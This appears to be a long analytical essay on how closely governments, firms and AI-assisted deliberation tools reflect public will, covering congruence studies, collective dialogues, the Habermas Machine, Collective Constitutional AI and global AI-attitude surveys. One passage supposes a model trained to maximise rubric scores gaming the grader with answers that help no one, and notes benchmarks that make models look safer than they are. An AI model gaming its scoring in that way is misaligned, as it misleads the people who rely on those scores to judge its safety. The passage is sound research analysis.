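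| | 10th income percentile | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.145 | 0.009 | 0.348 |
| Netherlands | 0.308 | 0.380 | 0.613 |
| Norway | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.538 |
| Sweden | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.207 |
| All four | 0.163 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

In Germany and Sweden, only the high-income figure differs from zero by more than chance would explain, and the German figures come from just 222 proposals. Norway and the Netherlands responded to every income group, but most to the richest. Sweden's incomes are among the more equal in the world, so a narrow income gap evidently does not guarantee a narrow gap in influence.

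Persson and Sundell found no sign that the gap was wider where incomes were more unequal, fewer workers belonged to unions, fewer people voted, or campaign finance rules were weaker. Their measure of campaign finance covered only whether parties had to disclose donations, so limits on donations might still help. They suggest looking instead for causes in how few parties voters can choose from and how many members of parliament come from well-off backgrounds. If politicians' backgrounds are the cause, the better record of public wishes that Konya and colleagues want might change little, because politicians could read it and still trust their own judgment.

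Persson and Sundell's averages come close to the 60 percent that Konya and colleagues assign to liberal democracies, but none of this evidence confirms that figure. If half the public supported each proposal, a government that decided by tossing a coin would have a congruence of 50 percent, so only the few points above 50 count as an achievement.

### What a match between policy and opinion can't show

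Policy can match public opinion without the public having influenced it. If middle-income Americans get what they want only because richer people want it too, they will lose as soon as the two groups disagree. They would then have less power than the residents of the Provider's town, whose machine would have followed them if they changed their minds. Someone who cares only about outcomes might accept such a coincidence, but the argument from agency requires people to have some control.

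Opinion may also follow policy. Suppose a prime minister decides to build a railway and spends a year promoting it. A pollster then finds that 65 percent of voters support the railway, and the government builds it. In the data, the government would appear to have followed public opinion, even though it had persuaded the public to support the railway. Persson and Sundell reduce this problem by measuring policy after opinion, but that would not detect persuasion that began before the poll.

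Polls record quick answers rather than the considered ones that Konya and colleagues' definition of will requires. For example, Bashir notes that middle-income Americans often oppose foreign aid much more than the wealthy do, and that most Americans think it takes up far more of the federal budget than it does. When Congress approves aid, the data may count this as a defeat for ordinary citizens, even if some of them would support it once they knew the cost. On other subjects, better information might move people further from current policy. So the studies may overstate or understate how closely governments follow people's considered wishes.

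Pollsters also have to choose the questions, and they mostly ask about proposals that politicians or journalists are already discussing. Proposals that powerful groups keep off the agenda are therefore missing from the data. The surveys also count mild and strong preferences equally. A government could agree with 80 percent of people on 80 percent of questions and still get wrong the few they care about enough to protest over.

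The data all come from a period when governments needed their citizens' work and taxes. If AI reduced that need, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the data would be a poor guide to how far governments would then follow the public.

### What sales reveal about consumers

Customers' purchases give firms constant evidence of what people want. According to Konya and colleagues, a corporation learns consumers' will from market research and from how many units it sells at what price. It has a motive to serve that will because people pay more for products they want and may prefer firms whose public values match their own.

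This works well for bread, but less well when people have very different amounts of money, because sales are measured in dollars, while the will matrix counts people. A drug company may earn more from a wrinkle cream than from a cure for a disease that kills people who can't afford treatment. The company is responding accurately to its customers, but they don't include the people who most need its research.

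Sales can be a poor guide even to what customers want. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez and Christopher Roth used real payments to measure how much college students valued their TikTok and Instagram accounts. Users wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, if other students stayed on the platform. But the same users would on average have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Economists would usually take the first pair of figures alone as evidence that the platforms made users much better off.

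The two answers are consistent because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes, invitations and gossip, while one who leaves with everybody else misses much less. Each student therefore has a good reason to stay on a platform that many of them wish did not exist, and the company sees only that they stay. College students are especially likely to feel left out, and people might answer differently about leaving for good, so the amounts may not apply more widely. But the experiment does show that a product can be popular even though its users would vote to abolish it. Sales data would not reveal this, because nobody can pay to make everyone else leave, but a vote or public consultation could at least include the question.

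Companies funded by advertising often sell nothing to their users. They measure engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested how well engagement reflects what people want. They had about 800 Twitter users rate posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer its political ones.

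Konya and colleagues exclude mindless swiping from their definition of will, and these results support that decision. But asking people what they want to see has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, they found less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, along with signs that users would see fewer posts from the other side. A platform cannot satisfy a user who sincerely wants both to be well informed and never to read an opponent's opinion.

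### Low approval as evidence

Konya and colleagues write that many democracies are "chronically failing" to reflect public will. They cite the approval ratings of Congress, which was only about 20 percent among Americans in 2023, and of the British government, which was similarly low. Other surveys also show widespread discontent. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed thirty of them in late 2023 and found that 39 percent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 44 percent had little or none. In twelve high-income democracies that the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, a median of 64 percent of people were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working.

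These figures show that people are unhappy, but a government can follow its voters closely and still displease most of them. Suppose 40 percent of a country wants higher taxes, 40 percent lower taxes and 20 percent no change. The government leaves taxes alone, which by Black's theorem would beat either other option in a majority vote. If people approve only when they get their first choice, the government's approval rating is 20 percent, the same as Congress's. Raising or cutting taxes would double its approval but make it less representative.

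People also judge governments on things other than policy. A recession, a scandal or rising food prices can lower a government's rating even if it follows public opinion as closely as before. Approval of Congress as a whole is a poor measure of how voters regard their own representatives, most of whom win when they run again. High approval can be just as misleading, since people in a country that imprisons critics may not answer pollsters honestly.

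Still, discontent is relevant. Persson and Sundell cite research by Benjamin Ferland showing that people are more satisfied with democracy when policy is closer to what they want. In the OECD's survey, trust in government was 69 percent among those who felt that people like them had a say in what it does, and 22 percent among those who felt they had none. People may trust a government because it listens, or they may believe it listens because they already trust it. To tell which, researchers would have to give some people a real say and see whether their trust rose.

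## Experiments on finding and applying a shared view

Ordinary polls record few considered opinions, so researchers have tested several ways to help large groups think through an issue and find where their views overlap. A few have also tested ways to make a language model act on these shared views.

### Poll, discuss, poll again

Deliberative polling estimates what the public would think if everyone had time to study an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988. Organisers poll a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to question experts and talk in small moderated groups. Then they poll the same participants again. Participants don't have to agree, because the organisers want to know how their answers change.

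Answers can also change because of the news, so a good test needs a control group. Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn (2021) used one in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, their study of America in One Room. At this event, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing five major national issues. The control group did not attend but answered the same questions before and after. Among those who attended, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and came to dislike each other much less. About a year later, participants also voted differently from the control group.

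This is strong evidence that the weekend changed people's minds, but it doesn't show which part did, because the control group missed the briefing, the experts and the company of political opponents. The organisers also chose the issues and the proposals, so the event could not reveal concerns missing from the agenda.

Such events are hard to enlarge. In-person assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how familiar methods each give up one of these. An election includes everyone equally but doesn't require much thought.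 An online forum can include many people and plenty of discussion, but organised groups may dominate it. A deliberative poll counts participants equally and has them think carefully, but it includes only a few hundred people.

### Collective dialogues

Polis and Remesh are tools for collective dialogues, in which people vote on what other participants have written. Polis shows participants each other's statements in random order, and they can agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone, which makes it harder to start a quarrel but also hinders reasoned debate. The software then groups people who vote alike and displays the statements typical of each group.

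A Remesh session is more like a moderated meeting. The moderator asks everyone each question at the same time, and participants vote on single answers and choose between pairs of them. After a few minutes, participants see how many people agreed with their answer, and the moderator can use the results to ask a follow-up question. A typical session has about ten questions and lasts 15 minutes to an hour.

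Both tools can also look for agreement between people who usually disagree, which is known as bridging-based ranking. Besides Remesh's method of comparing each statement's lowest support in any group, there is a version from Community Notes, the system on the social network X that decides which user-written corrections to display. It fits this formula to people's votes:

$$\hat{v}(s,p) \approx \mu + i_p + i_s + f_p \cdot f_s$$

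Here $\hat{v}(s,p)$ is person *p*'s predicted vote on statement *s*, where 1 means agreement and −1 disagreement. The terms $\mu$ and $i_p$ account for how readily people in general, and this person in particular, agree with statements. The numbers $f_p$ and $f_s$ place the person and the statement on the main axis of disagreement, such as left versus right. The term $i_s$ is the remaining support a statement gets, regardless of side.

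Suppose a left-wing voter has an $f_p$ of −1 and a right-wing voter has one of 1, and that $\mu$ and $i_p$ are zero. A statement with a slant of 0.6 and an $i_s$ of 0.1 scores 0.7 with the right-wing voter and −0.5 with the left-wing one. A second statement, with a slant of 0.1 and an $i_s$ of 0.5, scores 0.6 and 0.4. The right-wing voter slightly prefers the first statement, but the second scores well with both voters. The computer learns the slants from the votes, so nobody has to say which side they are on.

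### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The hardest real test of these methods took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes how Konya and his colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations. They held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel, then a joint one. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues and about 120 in the joint one.

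The separate dialogues were meant to build enough trust for the joint one. Each group named "red lines" that it would not cross and ones that it would not accept the others crossing. These partly matched. Palestinians named calls for forced displacement as one of their main red lines, and Israeli Jews had said that they would not talk about deporting Palestinians. Some people disputed the Israeli red line against justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 because they feared it would prevent discussion of the attack's causes. The facilitators and stakeholders reviewing the results agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line but explaining what led to it would not.

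In each dialogue, bridging-based ranking picked out promising statements, and a model from the GPT-4 family condensed them into a short list. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the wording, and everyone then voted on each statement on the list. The organisers calculated support separately for each of the three groups, so that the largest could not outvote the others.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 percent support in every group. The first was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. The dialogue also produced five messages to people in the region. At least 96 percent of each group agreed that both peoples have a right to self-determination. The lowest support, 84 percent, was for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion.

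The participants had chosen to work for peace, so the figures are very weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. There was also no control group, and the same people might have reached the same demands in a weekend of ordinary negotiation, although the organisers say many people had doubted that any meaningful common ground existed. The clearest gain was speed, since condensing the statements with a language model took hours, while negotiating a text on such sensitive matters can take months.

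Konya and his colleagues warn that bridging tends to favour bland statements, since people agree more easily on abstract ones. For example, agreeing to "Recognize both sides' trauma" commits people to little. A call for a ceasefire and hostage release is more specific, but it leaves open who would govern Gaza afterwards. A peace agreement would have to settle such questions, and high agreement on a short list of statements does not show that people would accept the answers.

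### The Habermas Machine

A language model can write a new statement for the whole group instead of choosing among statements that participants have written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested such a system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions.

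Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The rule satisfies independence of clones, which means that near-copies of a draft don't split its vote. Members then rank several of the best drafts, criticise the winner in writing, and vote on revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

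To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and made one randomly chosen member of each group its mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

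The machine did somewhat better than a briefly trained volunteer, but the comparison doesn't show that it would beat a professional mediator, who would normally talk with the participants and revise a draft after hearing objections. The human mediators in the experiment had no chance to revise.

Criticism did improve the machine's own statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into criticizing the first one. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write criticisms of every statement, but the machine was given the criticisms for only some of them. People ranked those statements higher, so the content of the criticisms made a difference.

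Groups were also less divided after discussion through the machine, but not after people simply read one another's opinions. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five split three to two scores 20 percent, and if one of the two changes sides, it scores 60 percent. However, support for the majority's position also rose, and the score cannot show whether people changed sides because of a good argument in the group statement or just because they noticed they were outnumbered.

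The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional share. Whether this is fair depends on what people want from a group statement. The extra weight might reassure a minority, but a minister who read only the final text could overestimate how many people shared the minority's concerns.

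The participants were 5,734 people living in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through an online platform for paid tasks. The main results held in a smaller "virtual citizens' assembly", whose members the researchers chose to match the country's population. The choice of questions may limit the findings more than the choice of people. A language model generated the questions, and the researchers left out those likely to provoke offensive comments, so they tested the machine less on the subjects where people most need a mediator.

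### Objections to machine mediation

Some critics think the experiment measured the wrong thing. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to one another. He adds that Habermas himself never said people should organise discussion around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also argue that such tools treat political conflict as a technical problem and bypass the organisations that usually mediate between citizens and the state.

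The first objection has some force because members of a group exchange messages only with the machine and never talk to each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise calls for AI to support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. In America in One Room, by contrast, people who had disliked the other party spent a weekend with its supporters. A paragraph that everyone can accept may help a committee finish its work but do little to improve how its members feel about each other.

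Other people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans judged how useful AI would be for various tasks in a deliberation. They were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. They had not seen a real system, so some might change their minds after trying one. But if sceptics stay away, the group that takes part could be unrepresentative even if organisers invite a representative sample.

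The 2024 Habermas Machine used specially trained versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, but Tessler and colleagues noted in 2026 that someone could now build a similar system from an ordinary chatbot. They also reported that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. A chatbot that just summarises everyone's opinions would leave that step out. *Habermolt* (2026), subtitled "Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives", argues that AI mediators can already handle thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Handing that work to AI representatives would save time, but it would also remove the part in which people think about what they want.

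### What missing votes can hide

Large dialogues also rely on elicitation inference, which predicts the votes that people had no time to cast. Developers have usually judged these predictions by how many individual votes they get right. In 2026, Lequeu and colleagues tested whether the predictions also get the overall results right. In their example, a model predicts 75 percent of the hidden votes correctly but puts a popular proposal's approval at 40 percent instead of 80.

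The researchers used fourteen consultations from the civic platforms Polis, Remesh and Make.org. The largest, on the future of Europe, had more than 54,000 participants writing in 22 languages. The researchers hid some of the votes, had several kinds of model predict them, and compared the results.

Accuracy in predicting individual votes was a poor guide to performance on other measures. The most accurate method ranked only fifth at keeping proposals' approval rates plausible. No method kept approval rates within the expected margin of error for 95 percent of the proposals in any consultation. In the three consultations that recorded participants' backgrounds, even the best method misstated the worst-affected group's support for a proposal by an average of 21.7 percentage points. An error that large could make a proposal that divides young and old appear to have the support of both.

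The researchers also grouped people who voted alike, first using only the real votes and then including the predicted ones. On a scale where 100 means the two groupings are identical and 0 means they overlap no more than expected by chance, the best method averaged 22.9. Remesh's method, STUMP, best balanced accuracy with these other measures, but it still distorted the results considerably.

Some of the apparent distortion may come from the test. The researchers estimated each group's true support from a limited number of hidden votes, so chance alone would produce some error. People who vote on a proposal may also differ from those who never saw it, in which case a good model should change the proposal's approval rate. But these effects probably don't explain the whole problem. When each participant cast more votes, individual predictions improved and errors about groups shrank, but approval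 rates and clusters of like-minded people were hardly any better preserved.

The peacebuilding project avoided part of this danger by having everyone vote on the final list, so predicted votes could not create false support for a demand. They could still have kept a good statement off the list without anyone knowing.

### Which opinions reach the list

Even with perfect data, organisers have to choose a few opinions from hundreds to show to officials or to discuss in the next round. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared rules for making that choice, using Remesh dialogues about protest with up to 307 Americans per question.

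Choosing the most popular opinions can leave a large minority unrepresented. Suppose 60 of a district's 100 residents approve of three different statements about trams, and the other 40 approve only of one about a village bus. The three most popular statements are then all about trams. A rule called justified representation prevents this. When *n* people choose *k* statements, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same statement must include someone who approves of a selected one. With 100 people and three statements, a group of 34 is large enough, so the 40 bus supporters qualify and the list must include their statement.

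On the more controversial questions, rules of this kind left the fewest people without a selected opinion they approved of, at least when the list was very short. Choosing by popularity did about as badly as choosing at random, or worse. Bridging fell in between and was best at finding an opinion that every political group could accept. Hafid and colleagues' own version, designed to avoid near-duplicates as well, did best overall. They got similar results with data from a British citizens' assembly in which every vote was real, so predicted votes do not explain the pattern.

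The choice of rule should therefore depend on the list's purpose. A mediator who needs a first point of agreement has reason to use bridging, while a parliament that wants to know what different people care about would do better with a representative list. Either way, the organisers choose how much disagreement officials see. Nobody has yet shown whether this choice changes what officials decide, since Hafid and colleagues tested the rules on old data rather than in a live deliberation.

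### Giving a language model public principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to turn a list of shared opinions into the behaviour of an AI system. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The project built on constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges possible answers against written principles and further training favours the better ones. Anthropic normally writes the principles, but for this project about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on them through Polis.

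The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on the company's. The first model showed less social bias in nine categories and was about as good at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse to answer.

This was the first language model trained on principles from such a process, and the comparison model makes it likely that the principles caused the differences. But a lower bias score doesn't show that a model follows all the principles people voted for. Principles also need interpretation. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". The model has to decide what counts as good, so some of the power to set values passes from the public to the model.

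*Chain of Alignment* tries to solve this by separating what people want from how to achieve it. Suppose Alice wants a chatbot to help people survive a health crisis, but she has no medical training. If she compares two answers, she may choose the one that does more harm. In this method, the public therefore provides the objectives, and experts judge which rules would achieve them.

Konya and colleagues tried it on questions about mental health, which they divided into general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans suggested objectives in a Remesh dialogue. GPT-4 drafted a list from the statements with broad support, seven mental health experts revised it, and about 300 members of the public voted on the result. The researchers dropped any objective supported by 75 percent or less of voters overall, or by 66 percent or less of its least favourable group.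 Between 96 and 98 percent of participants supported each final list, including at least 92 percent of every group by age, party, religion and other characteristics.

An earlier project of theirs had produced a policy on the same subject with 76 percent support. They suggest that people who disagree about what a chatbot should do may still agree about what it should achieve. This is plausible, but removing less popular objectives also helped, and people can support a general aim while disagreeing about what to give up for it. Almost everyone might want a chatbot both to protect a suicidal user and to respect that user's privacy, but this agreement would not settle whether the chatbot should contact the user's family.

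The experts then produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question and judged how much each rule would help. A language model, GPT-4o, checked how well a chatbot's answer followed the rules, and a formula combined its verdicts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_r \phi_r\, w_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

$\phi_r$ ranges from −1 if the answer breaks rule *r* to 1 if it follows it. The weight $w_r$ is the share of experts who thought the rule would help achieve an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. If an answer follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

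Mental health experts separately judged 65 answers, and the scores matched their judgments well, with a correlation of 0.841. Given one answer that the experts thought served the objectives and one that they thought did not, the formula would score the first higher about 96 percent of the time. But the formula averages the rules, so following many minor ones can make up for breaking a vital one. If ten rules have equal weight, an answer that follows nine of them and breaks a rule against describing methods of suicide still scores 0.8. Sixty-five answers are too few to show how often this would happen.

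Konya and colleagues did not report training a model with these scores. A model trained to maximise them might give answers that GPT-4o rates highly but that help no one, and a test on answers written before such training would not detect this. The later experiments that Großmann cites add to this worry because they suggest that benchmarks can make models look safer than they are.

The full calculation in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), in which a model predicts an answer's effects and scores them against people's wishes, has had even less testing. In an appendix, Konya and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 on a few prompts, including questions about abortion, LSD and suicide. They then gave GPT-4 a single example and had it score the predicted effects against three statements. The models produced sensible-looking predictions and scores, so the steps can be run in sequence.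 But the appendix does not compare the scores with people's judgments or the predictions with real outcomes. Today's far more capable models would probably make better predictions, but someone would still have to check them against real effects.

### Whether losers accept the result

The researchers in all these projects mostly looked for agreement. Governments also have to make decisions that many people oppose, and a decision can fail if the losers refuse to accept it. Fulay and colleagues tested whether hearing from other participants makes losing easier to accept. They recruited 181 people in the United States, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives, and had them vote on three proposals about work, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour.

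The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Another saw a chart of other participants' predicted views and had to open at least three profiles, which contained recordings of people describing their experiences. A third group did both and a fourth did neither. Everyone then learned that the decision on each proposal had gone against them.

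Among people who had not been through the interview, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. The effect on their willingness to comply was only 0.34 standard deviations, and the evidence for it was weaker. Their opinions on the proposals hardly changed, so they had not simply switched to the winning side.

The chart raised trust much less among people who had given an interview, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing. If so, organisers who ask people for more of their time may make defeat harder to accept. One participant said in a follow-up interview that "they must have listened" when a vote went their way, but that they would not feel heard otherwise.

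The decisions had no real consequences, and complying with an imaginary minimum wage costs nothing. The researchers had also fixed the results by showing each person a selection of profiles in which most people appeared to disagree with that person, so that the outcome would look like a fair majority decision. This was a reasonable way to study losing, since everyone lost under similar conditions, but the recordings therefore increased people's trust in a vote that nobody had counted. A government or company could use the same technique to make an unfair decision easier to accept, so higher trust is not enough to show that a decision is legitimate, and people would also need a way to check the count.

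## Surveys of what people want from AI and who should decide

Few of the deliberation experiments included people from more than one or two countries. Surveys cover far more of the world, so they are better evidence of how much people worldwide agree about AI and who they want in charge of it.

### How far countries agree

The best-known early study, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), was an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Players from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. Overall, they strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But when the researchers grouped 130 countries by their players' choices, they found three regional clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan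 and Indonesia. The preference for people over pets was weaker in a Southern cluster made up largely of Latin American countries.

Most of the players were educated men in their twenties and thirties who had come across the game online, so they did not represent their countries. Even a representative sample would not have settled how to program a car. Saving the young was among the players' strongest preferences, but a German government commission had already decided in 2017 that a car must never choose whom to save by age.

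Recent polls have better samples but mostly ask about general feelings. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally, according to IT-Online. A year later, Gallup seemed to find the opposite, with positive feelings about AI more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

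The two organisations polled different sets of countries, but wording probably explains part of the gap. Someone who finds AI useful may feel positive about it without being excited. Many people also have mixed feelings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 59 percent of people worldwide think AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks and that 52 percent say these products make them nervous. The figures total 111 percent, so at least 11 percent must have said both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, likewise describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal and often felt by the same people.

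People in rich countries tend to worry more about AI, even though many of them use it every day. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Wealth is only part of the explanation, since attitudes also differ among rich countries. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 25 to 28 percent of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42 percent of Danes and 49 percent of Spaniards.

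People also disagree about AI more within countries than between them. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The share who worried that machines and AI would take over many human jobs ranged from 43 percent in Finland to 82 percent in the Philippines. Yet differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in answers about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery.

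These findings are compatible because every country contains many people on each side. Finland and the Philippines are the two extremes, but even in a sample drawn half from each, nationality would account for only about 16 percent of the variation in who worries about jobs. Konya and colleagues favour aligning local systems with local wills, but on questions like these, most of the disagreement would remain within each country.

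### The Global Dialogues

The Global Dialogues are the closest thing so far to the public record of humanity's will that Konya and colleagues want. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, runs them on Remesh's software. The group's *Global Dialogues* explains that companies, governments and researchers can submit questions for the participants.

Each round has about 1,000 participants. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. (Its annual review for 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, gives six rounds and over 10,000 people, which is hard to reconcile with rounds of that size.)

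Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, recruits the participants. According to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), Prolific gives each region a quota based on its share of the world's population, so if Southeast Asia has 8.5 percent of the world's people, it gets 8.5 percent of the places. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has plenty of members. In regions with few members, anyone there can take a place until none are left, so one or two countries could fill most of the quota.

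The quotas also can't correct for who joins Prolific. People who earn money from online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, and they need a device, an internet connection and one of the seven languages on offer. By comparison, UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) used 36 languages for 21 countries. So the Global Dialogues may well overstate how much people worldwide use and trust AI.

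Within those limits, participants across regions shared concerns about fairness and misinformation. They wanted AI systems to be transparent, to explain their decisions and to give people a way to challenge those decisions. Most saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children (81 percent), but most also feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it (87 percent) and supported actively discouraging attachment (73 percent).

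Respondents agreed less about particular uses. About 54 percent found AI companions for lonely people acceptable, and 17 percent said the same of AI romantic partners. Nearly everyone might agree that AI should reduce loneliness without harming relationships between people, but that agreement would not settle whether a company should sell AI romantic partners to lonely people.

Fifty-three percent of respondents expected AI to improve their community's well-being, but 55 percent expected it to make good jobs harder to find. Neither figure shows how many good jobs people would give up for the other benefits, which a government or an AI system would need to know if it had to choose between them.

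A survey question about a trade-off can let people avoid it by choosing both options. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 3 percent wanted AI alone, 14 percent wanted a human alone, and 81 percent wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw this as a sign of distrust in AI. It could also be ordinary caution, since a second reader might catch a mistake. To learn how much people value human involvement for its own sake, a pollster would have to tell them that the human made the readings slower, more expensive or less accurate.

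### Whether to build superintelligence

Much of the polling on superintelligence comes from the United States, often from groups that want tighter rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 to 14 percent. Voters of both parties also said that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. This condition leaves open who would judge whether a system met it and how certain they would have to be.

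The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* groups people who want regulation, and might welcome a superintelligence that passed every test, with people who want prohibition and would still object. Two-thirds of the adults surveyed thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards, and about half expected superhuman AI within five years.

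Fear of extinction is widespread, but its measured extent depends heavily on the question asked. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. They may, but people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that when the American magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters in mid-2026 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, 27 percent called it likely.

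In a 2026 Public First survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse (GZERO Media, 2026). These answers give governments a reason to be careful, but they do not show that the world wants a ban. Someone may fear losing control of AI and still want their country to build it before a rival does.

### Whom people trust to decide

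People are more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI than to trust the United States or China, the two countries that lead in building it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 55 percent had at least some trust in their own country, 53 percent in the European Union, 37 percent in the United States and 27 percent in China, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

These averages hide large differences between countries. In India, 89 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted theirs, the lowest share of any country in a survey from Stanford's index cited by dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. Pew's 2026 survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries also found that people in several places, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Pakistan, trusted China more than the United States or the European Union, according to The News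 International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). An international body for AI would therefore have trouble winning the world's trust if one of the great powers dominated it.

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but most also don't trust it to do so. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 percent said the government had done too little. A few months later, 67 percent told Pew they did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59 percent did not trust companies to manage it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). If both samples represent the same public and few people changed their minds between the surveys, at least 32 percent of Americans think the government has done too little and also don't trust it to regulate AI.

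People can consistently want AI regulated and doubt that regulators are competent, just as they can think that the police do too little about burglary and also doubt their competence. Supporting regulation therefore does not mean supporting whatever regulators decide. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters also do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's interest.

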